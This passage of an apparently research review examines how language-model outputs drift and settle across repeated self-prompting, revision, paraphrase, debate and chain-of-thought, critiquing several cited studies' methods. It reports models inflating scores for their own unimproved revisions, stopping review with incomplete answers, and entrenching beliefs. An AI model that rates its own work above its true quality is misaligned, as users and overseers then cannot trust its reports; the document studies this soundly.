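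GPT-4o's chains also ended in the same place from every start, at a coin that always lands heads. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave "all tails" but not "all heads", where they eventually got stuck. The small model Gemma-2-2B avoided the other extreme, and its chains ended at "all tails". A chain's endpoint can therefore be independent of its start and still show little more than how the model treats one unusual case.

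So the test can rule out sampling from a posterior, but passing it doesn't prove that the model samples, because a learner that always reports the mean of its posterior would pass too. The Claude models' results around 0.5 fit either kind of learner. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so its two peaks could still have either explanation.

The evidence is better for lifespans. All the models that Cui and Yu tested ended with similar distributions from different starting ages. None of them followed the deterministic rule of predicting that each man would die at his current age. That rule corresponds to repeating the share of heads, because if a man's current age is equally likely to be any year of his life, the lifespan that makes the observed age most probable is that age itself.

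There is also a way to look for a prior without running a chain, which is to ask a question whose evidence favours no answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted each string along the alphabet. They model the log-odds between any two answers as

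log-odds = fixed preference + evidence in the question + noise.

A random string contains no evidence about the shift, so averaging over many strings leaves the model's fixed preference. All three models favoured some shifts over others, each in its own pattern. The method doesn't require the models to follow Bayes' rule, and Cheng and colleagues present the recovered prior as a summary of behaviour, not as something stored inside the model. They didn't compare this prior with how often each shift occurs in training text.

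### Keeping the question and the last answer

In theory, a chain that keeps the question in view should settle at an answer that reflects the evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, studied eight models in roughly this situation. After each answer, they asked the question again, with only the latest answer carried over. They describe the outcome with two rates. Let c be the probability that a correct answer stays correct, and r the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If Aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

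Aₜ₊₁ = cAₜ + r(1 − Aₜ).

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches r/(1 − c + r), where c is the share of correct answers the model keeps in each round and r is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this value by c − r. If c is 90% and r is 30%, accuracy settles at 75%. Over five rounds, it rises to 30%, 48%, 59%, 65% and 69% if all the first answers are wrong, and falls to 90%, 84%, 80%, 78% and 77% if they are all correct.

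Yang and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B's first answers themselves, setting its initial accuracy to six values from 0 to 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value each time. They could also predict accuracy over five rounds from rates measured in a single round. These results are good evidence that the model's accuracy stops depending on its first answers.

The experiment gives no evidence that the endpoint is tied to training frequencies, but it couldn't have detected a link, because accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. If a model's errors gradually shifted toward one familiar wrong answer, the accuracy curve could look the same as if the errors had stayed evenly spread.

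A stopping rule can make early answers matter again. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) analyses a procedure in which a model checks its own solution and stops once the solution passes. Passing is then an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves. If the model mistakenly approves a wrong solution, no later round can correct it.

### Keeping every earlier answer

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the model see all its earlier answers, which makes their experiment resemble the urn. In their method, prompted predictive resampling, they give the model a multiple-choice question and tell it to answer repeatedly, with one letter per line. Because there are only a few options, they can compute the exact probability of each one at every step. They then average each option's probability at each step over many sequences for the same question. If the model had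 the martingale property, these averages would stay the same from step to step.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average changed markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulating answers give the model evidence of its own uncertainty, since a run of identical letters indicates confidence and a mixture indicates doubt. At first there are too few letters to keep the probabilities steady.

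A technique called answer seeding involves asking the question in separate, ordinary calls and putting those answers in the prompt before the sequence begins. Five such answers removed most of the early drift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones reduced the drift further.

Seeding also changed where the answers settled. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, direct answers were right 78% of the time. The distributions from unseeded sequences gave the right answer only 50% of the time. One seed raised this to 74%, and five raised it to 78%. The unseeded sequences also did much worse than direct answers on the other two question sets. So without seeds, the answers appear to have moved away from the direct-answer distribution rather than back toward it.

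The instruction may be partly responsible, because a request for a series of answers can suggest that they should vary. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o likewise spread its random digits more evenly once it could see its earlier answers.

The early answers in the prompt seem to influence where the sequence settles. Kim and colleagues argue instead that seeding leaves the average endpoint unchanged. That would follow if the seeds had the same distribution as the sequence's own first answers, but the seeds come from a different prompt, and a gap of 28 percentage points is hard to reconcile with an unchanged endpoint.

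As with the urn, answers can lock in even when their average stays steady. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

Stability also doesn't make the probabilities accurate. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 for direct answers and 0.20 with five seeds, although it fell to 0.07 when Kim and colleagues combined the seeds with fine-tuning. They warn that their method stabilises incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones, and doesn't remove deep-seated biases.

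They didn't compare the stable distributions with corpus frequencies. A model might steadily give an option a 60% probability because the option is common in the training text, because it is correct, or because post-training favoured it.

### When the model grades its own revisions

Another problem arises when a model also decides whether its new answer is better than the old one. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, over up to ten rounds. One task was to translate from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. In each round, the model listed the errors in its current translation, revised it, and scored the result from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. The model replaced the old version only if it scored the revision higher.

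The scores rose, but the quality of the translations barely changed. A human annotator also scored the first and last versions of 50 translations from Yoruba and found no measurable improvement. GPT-4's scores exceeded the annotator's by an average of 8.1 points before revision and 14.6 after ten rounds. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6.

One sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed the disease. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and replaced a few other words, but the translation still said the rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4's own score for the translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

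Much of this inflation probably comes from the rule for accepting revisions. If a model's scores contain random errors, keeping only higher-scoring versions selects those it happens to overrate. This can happen without repeated revision. When Xu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write 32 translations of each sentence and choose the one it rated highest, its scores for the chosen translations were 20.9 points too high, compared with 8.8 when it wrote only one. Rising scores are therefore poor evidence that a model is drifting toward its prior.

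Another experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to showing a pull toward something learned in training. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrase another system's translations in its own style. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but all three models overrated them more. In the main experiment, repeated revision also made the text more fluent. Both findings suggest that models prefer a certain way of writing, which could influence many rounds of revision. But the researchers didn't measure whether that style is common in the training text.

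The translations improved from round to round when the models had reliable feedback. A separate program compared each translation with a correct one and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but no correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 got the sentence about the mice almost entirely right. Even without feedback, larger models did better than smaller ones. The overrating levelled off after about five rounds in the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

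### Repeated review in reasoning models

Models that reason at length might be better at reviewing their answers, since many already check their work as they reason. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, about two thirds of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to each problem against a checklist of about ten requirements. The models had five turns, one for the first answer and four to improve it.

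Most of them hardly improved. GPT-5 went from meeting every requirement on 27.5% of problems to 29.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist after its first answer, it reached 75.8%. Like the translation models, it could fix many of its mistakes but had trouble finding them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better at finding their mistakes.

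The models could also stop early, and on average they did so around the third or fourth turn, even though most of their answers were still incomplete. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its answers after the first turn, its reasoning was about 70% shorter. On one probability problem, it tried several approaches at first, but by the third turn it mostly checked that its existing solution was consistent.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how often DeepSeek-R1's responses changed between right and wrong. By their figures, the model kept 94% of its correct responses in the first revision and fixed about 3% of the wrong ones. In the second revision, it kept 57% and fixed 14%, so the two rates in Yang and colleagues' formula were far from constant here. The first revision looks like lock-in, since nearly all the responses stayed as they were, including the wrong ones. In the second, more responses went from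 right to wrong than from wrong to right. Neither result shows whether the wrong answers are common in training text.

More rounds of reflection don't seem to help much either. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models, over up to ten rounds. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few rounds. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went up and down without steadily improving.

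Feeding back the reasoning as well as the answer can make a model repeat itself. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, describe a procedure in which each round includes the question, the earlier reasoning and the earlier answer. To measure how much the answers vary, they sample several in each round, group those with the same meaning, and compute

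−Σ gⱼ log gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the share of answers in group j. With three samples, this semantic entropy is 1.10 if all the answers differ, 0.64 if two agree and 0 if all three agree. It tended to fall from round to round, though it rose for some questions. The new reasoning often closely resembled the old, and some correct answers became wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore stop when the answers mostly agree, and otherwise prompt the model to try a different line of reasoning.

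A separate critique step may also help. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), four small models criticised their solutions before revising them. Over several rounds, they kept turning wrong answers into right ones and made relatively few new mistakes. After four rounds, the solutions still scored between 0.80 and 0.97 for diversity, so the models weren't converging on a single line of reasoning. However, this score is for whole solutions, and different solutions can still lead to the same final answer.

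## Where does text settle when models keep rewriting it or talking to each other?

A chain of numbers can only move up or down, but a text can change in tone, length and wording while keeping its meaning. Some features of the text can therefore settle while others keep changing, and it can lose its original style while staying on the same subject.

### A telephone game for language models

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and then compare the last version with the first. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to test six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3. The first call gave the model a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. Each later call gave the model the same instruction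 and only the previous output. For each model and instruction, they ran five chains of 50 rounds from each of 20 starting texts.

After every round, programs measured four properties of the text. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of hard words. Length is the number of characters.

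To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the values at the two ends of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value.

The attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. As an invented example, suppose that for difficulty, I is 6 and s is 0.5. The position is then 12, and a text that starts at 20 will on average be at 16 after 50 rounds and at 14 after 100. In the earlier notation for beliefs, the position is c and the strength is k, with 50 rounds counted as one step. Strength measures how much of the initial value's influence is lost, separately for each property, and at a strength of 1 the final value doesn't depend on the initial one.

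Asking the model to continue the text produced the strongest attractors, and asking it to rephrase the text produced the weakest. This is probably because each call sees only the previous output, and a continuation doesn't have to repeat any earlier content, while a paraphrase does. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly 0.

A single round often gave little idea of where a chain would end. The text's difficulty barely changed in the first round but changed a lot over the whole chain. When the models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but by the ninth round Llama's were much less toxic.

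Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. However, their method finds one whenever the slope s is between −1 and 1, and because it uses a straight line, it can't find more than one. For both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters. A single attractor between them would describe few of the texts and would hide any influence of the starting text on which cluster a chain ends in.

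### Cycles in paraphrasing

Rephrasing had the weakest effect on those four properties, but the wording can settle within a few rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds each. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o mini called it a "safeguard" that keeps senators from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, it switched to a "protection" that stops them from "overpowering" the minority, and in round 9 it went back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

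Wang and colleagues measured such cycles using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a cycle. But the paraphrases also differed more from the previous version than from the one before that, as expected in a two-step cycle.

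The instruction to paraphrase helps explain this pattern, because the model can't leave a sentence as it is, and the previous wording is already a paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. In each round, they sampled ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one. This probably strengthened the cycles too, since passing on a random one made them weaker.

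As the rounds went on, the paraphrases became easier to predict. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it typically gives each token a probability of one half. The perplexity of each paraphrase given the previous version fell steadily to a low level, and so did the perplexity of the previous version given the paraphrase.

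These cycles don't seem specific to any one model, since they persisted when GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns paraphrasing. Paraphrases written by other models also became easier for Llama-3-8B to predict from round to round, which would not be expected if each model were moving toward wording that only it was likely to produce. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that many models move toward the same statistical optimum.

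At least part of the fall in perplexity has a simpler explanation. Llama was shown the previous version when predicting each paraphrase. After the first round, the models mostly replaced words with synonyms, so later paraphrases copied more of the previous version. That would make them easier for any competent model to predict, even if their wording had become no more common. Measuring perplexity without showing the previous version would separate the two explanations. Geng and colleagues' chains also suggest that models share only some of their preferences, since Qwen and Llama started from the same sentence and ended with different pairs of wordings.

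Text could fall into a perfect cycle and still keep its original meaning. A sentence about the filibuster remains about the filibuster after repeated rewriting, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve meaning best.

### Debates and the basin separation score

In a conversation, each reply responds to the whole exchange so far, so a model doesn't have to keep to the original subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In most debates, one side had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

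Ko and Geiping used a program to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average list for the topic, so that what remained reflected a model's way of talking more than the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' replies started close together and then moved apart, each model's toward its own region.

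Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score to test whether these end regions were distinct. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the average squared distance of its own final replies from their centre. All eight models scored above one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that the distance to the nearest model's replies is greater than the spread of a model's own replies.

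But every model is bound to score at least one. If W is the spread of a model's final replies around their centre, and D is the distance between the two centres, the average squared distance between the two sets is

W(A) + W(B) + D².

This divided by W(A) is always at least 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose replies were spread in exactly the same way around the same centre. Gemini Flash's ratio is 4.08, of which 1 comes from its own spread, about 2 from the wider spread of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, and only about 1.1 from the distance between the two models.

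The same experiments provide better evidence for separate regions. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group are closer to each other than to the nearest other group. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The grouping by model is weak, but a test with shuffled labels showed that it is very unlikely to be chance. The models also ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with new random seeds. They still moved apart when neither side had a position to defend.

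Debates on different topics didn't converge on a single kind of reply, though. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five. So the replies became easier to tell apart by model while still varying by topic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, another model rated this tendency at 0.33 for Haiku and 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Other models also commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku. On average, GPT-4.1 nano's final replies moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Haiku's moved only 27%. A model's endpoint therefore depends on the text it is responding to as well as on its weights.

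### Spiritual bliss and other endings

The best-known endpoint comes from conversations with no set topic. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and behaviour. Two copies of the model talked to each other for 30 turns after a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then began to thank each other profusely, and by the end most of the conversations were about cosmic unity or a shared consciousness. Many ended in emoji, Sanskrit words or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

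Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns and usually did not reach that state.

Later Claude models end their conversations differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in bliss (long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji). No model from the 4.5 generation onward did so. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

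Some non-Claude models also end in bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, starting from an open-ended prompt. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the stages of each conversation into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.5 reached these two phases before the conversation was half over and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach them.

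The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared with that generation, probably in part because the definitions differ. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any meditative ending and any collapse into symbols in their two phases, whereas Anthropic counted exchanges of single emoji separately. The opening prompts also differed, and five conversations per model is a small sample.

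Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue, not the characteristics of a particular model. Their results don't fully support this, because three of the seven models had the same kind of dialogue but mostly ended up elsewhere.

### What could produce these endpoints?

One explanation is that each reply slightly amplifies a small bias in the text before it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), a blog post, compares the conversations to people asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture over and over. Each copy changed the people in the picture only slightly, but they eventually became grotesque caricatures of Black people. The post suggests that the model had a slight bias toward diversity, too small to notice in one image. Similarly, if each message contained 10% more spiritual language than the one before, there would be about 17 times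 as much after 30 messages.

The telephone game supports this explanation, since a single round often revealed little about where the text would end up. But Claude Opus 4's bias toward talking about consciousness wasn't small, because the subject came up almost at once in nearly every conversation. Some biases also don't grow. In Ko and Geiping's debates without assigned positions, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Amplification also doesn't explain why a model has a particular bias.

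The bias might come from pretraining. Conversations between two copies of an assistant with no user and no task are unusual, so post-training may have done little to prepare models for them. Models might then fall back on patterns from the web. If so, a model's endpoints should resemble those of its pretrained version.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues report a result that could fit this explanation. They gave models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers within or close to the human range, while the post-trained version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. When six other models answered the questionnaire after a long conversation with a copy of themselves, their scores rose toward the human range, as might happen if they had partly returned to pretraining. However, a model that has just exchanged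 many warm or spiritual messages may rate the world more highly simply because of what those messages contain. Llama also wasn't among the models that held conversations, so there is no direct comparison between its pretrained answers and its answers after a conversation.

Post-training could also create the bias directly. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the character who best fits these traits is "kind of a hippie" who likes to talk about consciousness. This is only a guess, but it could explain how training without any spiritual aim might lead to conversations that end on spiritual themes.

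The changes between Claude generations are compatible with this, although Anthropic may also have changed the pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides some evidence that the habits are stable. In Anthropic's open-ended conversations, half of its exchanges were mainly about the conversation itself, the same habit Ko and Geiping measured in formal debates. But a stable habit could also come from pretraining.

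The clearest evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who compared Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B before and after post-training. The post-trained versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts than the pretrained ones, so post-training can change where text settles. Toxicity and positivity settled at nearly the same levels in both versions. Post-training strengthened the pull toward low toxicity but apparently didn't create it.

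These explanations can all be partly right, because amplification describes how a bias grows, while pretraining and post-training are possible sources of it. The evidence that post-training matters is fairly good for length and difficulty. For spiritual bliss it is only circumstantial, because nobody in these studies ran the same conversations with the pretrained versions of the models that reach it.

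### Can endpoints that differ between models be corpus statistics?

If two models learned from the same text and settle at different average lengths, at most one can match that text's average length. But most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so each model could be returning to the average length of a different corpus. To rule this out, we need comparisons that keep the corpus the same.

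In the telephone game, a pretrained model and its post-trained version settled at different text lengths and difficulties, even though they share the same pretraining text. The instruction also affected where the text settled, which became more positive when models continued it or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it. The average positivity of the pretraining text doesn't depend on the instruction, so it can't be the endpoint in every case.

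The corpus explanation could still hold if the relevant statistic depends on the context. A model might return to the way texts usually continue after a given opening, or to the way two AIs usually talk to each other in fiction. This version is harder to refute, because pretraining consists largely of learning what tends to follow what. It would also allow different endpoints for different prompts. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which texts count as similar contexts and then measure how those texts continue, which none of these studies did.

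When different models settle on the same kind of text, that doesn't prove they are returning to a statistic of their training data either. Low toxicity is the best candidate, since the pretrained versions were drawn to it too. But Perez and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers filter the pretraining data. If so, the models could be returning to the text they were trained on but not to the web as a whole. Even that is a guess without a measurement of how toxic the training text was.

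So differences between endpoints are good evidence against a pull toward one common set of web statistics, but they don't rule out a pull toward something each model learned in pretraining.

### From free text to a fixed question

These experiments differ from reasoning about a question in ways that probably make the pull stronger. In the telephone game, the original text disappears after the first round, whereas the question stays in view throughout a chain of thought. A paraphrase or a friendly message also has no single correct version that the model could use to notice it has drifted. In a calculation, a model that drifts toward a familiar but wrong answer can still check it against the numbers in the question.

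The differences between instructions also support this conclusion. The pull was weakest when the models had to preserve a text's meaning, and a question with a definite answer usually leaves even less freedom. In some of the conversations in Anthropic's experiments, the models began by inventing a small task for themselves but dropped it within a few turns. A user's question is harder to abandon because it stays at the start of the context and the model still has to answer it.

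Assigning a model a task at the start doesn't always prevent drift. Claude Opus 4 still reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of the automated safety tests in which Anthropic gave it a specific task or role. In one test, where an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing short verses about emptiness. Another model kept replying in these tests, so they don't show how often a model reasoning alone would lose track of a question.

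In a chain of thought, as in a conversation, the model's earlier words stay in the context. A style or habit could therefore build up during long reasoning as it does in conversation, and some long chains do end in verbatim loops. But a model might use its favourite phrases more and more while still working toward the correct result, just as a paraphrase can settle into a cycle without losing its meaning.

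When only two answers seem plausible, a model that keeps prompting itself to reconsider could alternate between them for the same reason that it alternates between two wordings in the paraphrase cycles. This cycle would be stable even if neither answer were common in the training data. Tracking the model's answer at successive points in the chain would show whether this happens.

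## How do a model's beliefs move during one long chain of thought?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how Qwen3 models' answers changed by interrupting their reasoning after every sentence. Each time, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded how the model completed it. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed briefly and then changed back (from C to B to C, for example) about three times per chain. Lasting changes were rarer, with long stretches of reasoning between them, so the models didn't usually alternate between two answers throughout the chain.

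This method shows only which answer has the highest probability. A model can keep the same answer while that answer's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, so testing for a pull on beliefs requires measuring the probabilities themselves.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models' reasoning for the martingale property, under which the direction of a belief's next change can't be predicted. They had six models reason step by step about yes-or-no questions: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then assigned a probability of "yes" to each point in the chain. If b is the belief before a step and Δb is the change during it, they fit the line

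Δb = β₀ + M·b

to the steps from many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The questions came from three domains. Some asked for forecasts of events and came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model ran with three system prompts, which makes 54 chain-of-thought settings in all.

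The score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but the scores in their table average 0.057. They average 0.086 only if negative scores are counted as positive.

These scores describe a single step, so small values can add up. If a belief of 0.5 does not move on average and the slope is the same at every step, a belief of 0.7 would reach 0.74 after five steps at the average score for forecasts, and 0.83 at the average score for value-laden questions.

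Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no system prompt. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides helped with forecasts, where none of the scores differed significantly from zero. But in paper review, all 18 debate scores were positive.

Set-ups with more entrenchment also produced worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For chain-of-thought forecasts, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 with one slightly worse. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across set-ups, which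 held when they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. They couldn't demonstrate the link for paper review. On questions with known answers, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

Higher scores go with worse forecasts, which helps to rule out good reasoning as the cause of the positive slope. Good reasoning can produce a positive slope if the model's first impressions are too cautious. For example, if claims it initially gives a probability of 0.7 are true 80% of the time, and claims it initially gives 0.3 are true 20% of the time, a model that then reasons perfectly will show a slope of 0.5. But in that case higher scores should go with better forecasts.

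### What the judge can and can't measure

The judge is the weakest part of this method. It was instructed to report its own belief about the question as an independent observer, not to guess what the model believed. The score therefore measures how much each step would change a reader's belief.

The judge also received the whole chain at once, with an instruction to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. If the ending still influenced its early readings, the slope would be too high, and even perfectly Bayesian reasoning would look entrenched. In chains that end at "yes", the early readings would be slightly raised and then rise further, and chains that end at "no" would show the reverse. Readings from two people and three other judge models correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because they did the same task in the same way.

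The three negative scores are also puzzling. All three come from paper review under a system prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. That instruction should produce the strongest entrenchment. Perhaps the one-sided arguments pushed the judge toward the same decision on most papers, regardless of its initial belief.

He and colleagues acknowledge they didn't systematically study reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind most models that reason at length. DeepSeek R1, the one such model in their main comparison, was clearly the least entrenched, though its score was still positive in all nine chain-of-thought settings. The results are therefore fair evidence of entrenchment in short, prompted reasoning by models from 2025 or earlier, and weaker evidence about the long chains of current models.

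### Does entrenchment preserve something learned in training?

In these domains, the positive scores are evidence against a pull toward one common value, such as 0.5. Training could still influence the model's beliefs, because the first impression that the reasoning strengthens may itself come from training. If so, the model starts from a learned bias and exaggerates it, rather than returning to it.

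Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how the strength of a model's initial belief relates to its reasoning and final answer. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and took the probabilities a model gave each option when answering without reasoning as its initial belief. When a model was confident in its direct answer, it was more likely to stay right or stay wrong after reasoning, even among questions of similar difficulty. Its reasoning was also shorter, explained the favoured answer more, and argued less against the others.

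This may explain why reasoning helps more with some tasks than with others. Mistral-7B was often confident from the start on everyday knowledge questions, and its accuracy on them was 71% without reasoning and 69% with it. On algebra problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 22% to 34%. Wan and colleagues suggest that initial beliefs come from related material in the training data, but they didn't measure how often that material occurs. A confident answer may also stay the same because the model has no further information that would change it.

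Models can stick to a conclusion after new information weakens it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests this with cases such as a general rule that turns out to have an exception. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled the new information as weakening the conclusion, but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed.

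A more extreme theory of lock-in has little support. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) assume that a model picks a hypothesis at the start, never abandons it, and grows more confident as it writes. They predict that the average gap between confidence and accuracy first shrinks and then widens as reasoning gets longer. On 47 trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error instead rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with light reasoning, then fell to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with heavy reasoning, which couldn't happen if the model never abandoned its first hypothesis.

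Even these figures are unreliable. Hiremath and Hiremath could score only 42% of the responses. They also report that, under heavy reasoning, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.245 and the calibration error was 0.015. These two figures can't both be right, because under the paper's formula the calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

### When new data arrive between steps

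The same score has the opposite sign in tasks where the model receives new evidence along the way. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on searches for the best protein variant, molecule or set of reaction conditions. One task offered 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten cycles, the model reasoned, proposed a few combinations to test, and then received the results. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model gave to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of the best combination.

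The slopes were negative at every cycle. Beliefs also moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. Akke and colleagues infer that the first results overwrote most of the prior. They conclude that the models overreact to data in these tasks and that they can rule out entrenchment. They corrected for random errors in the judge's readings. Such errors push the slope downward, because a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, so they can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores.

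Akke and colleagues' interpretation of the negative slopes is that one good result raises an option too far and later results bring it back down, but a pull toward an even split among the options would leave the same trace. They report a further test, which compares the squared movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, defined as 1 − Σb². If b′ is the belief after a step, the difference between these two quantities is

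−2 Σ b(b′ − b).

Apart from the corrections for noise, this is positive exactly when the slope is negative, so the test adds no independent support.

The experiment makes a pull toward learned beliefs about chemistry unlikely. In one version, the prompt contained no chemistry and the options were named after cars, animals and trees, yet the models overreacted to a similar degree.

Some learned preferences survived. In one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that belonged to the best combination. A prior against an option persists if the model never tries that option, because the model then collects no data that could overwrite it.

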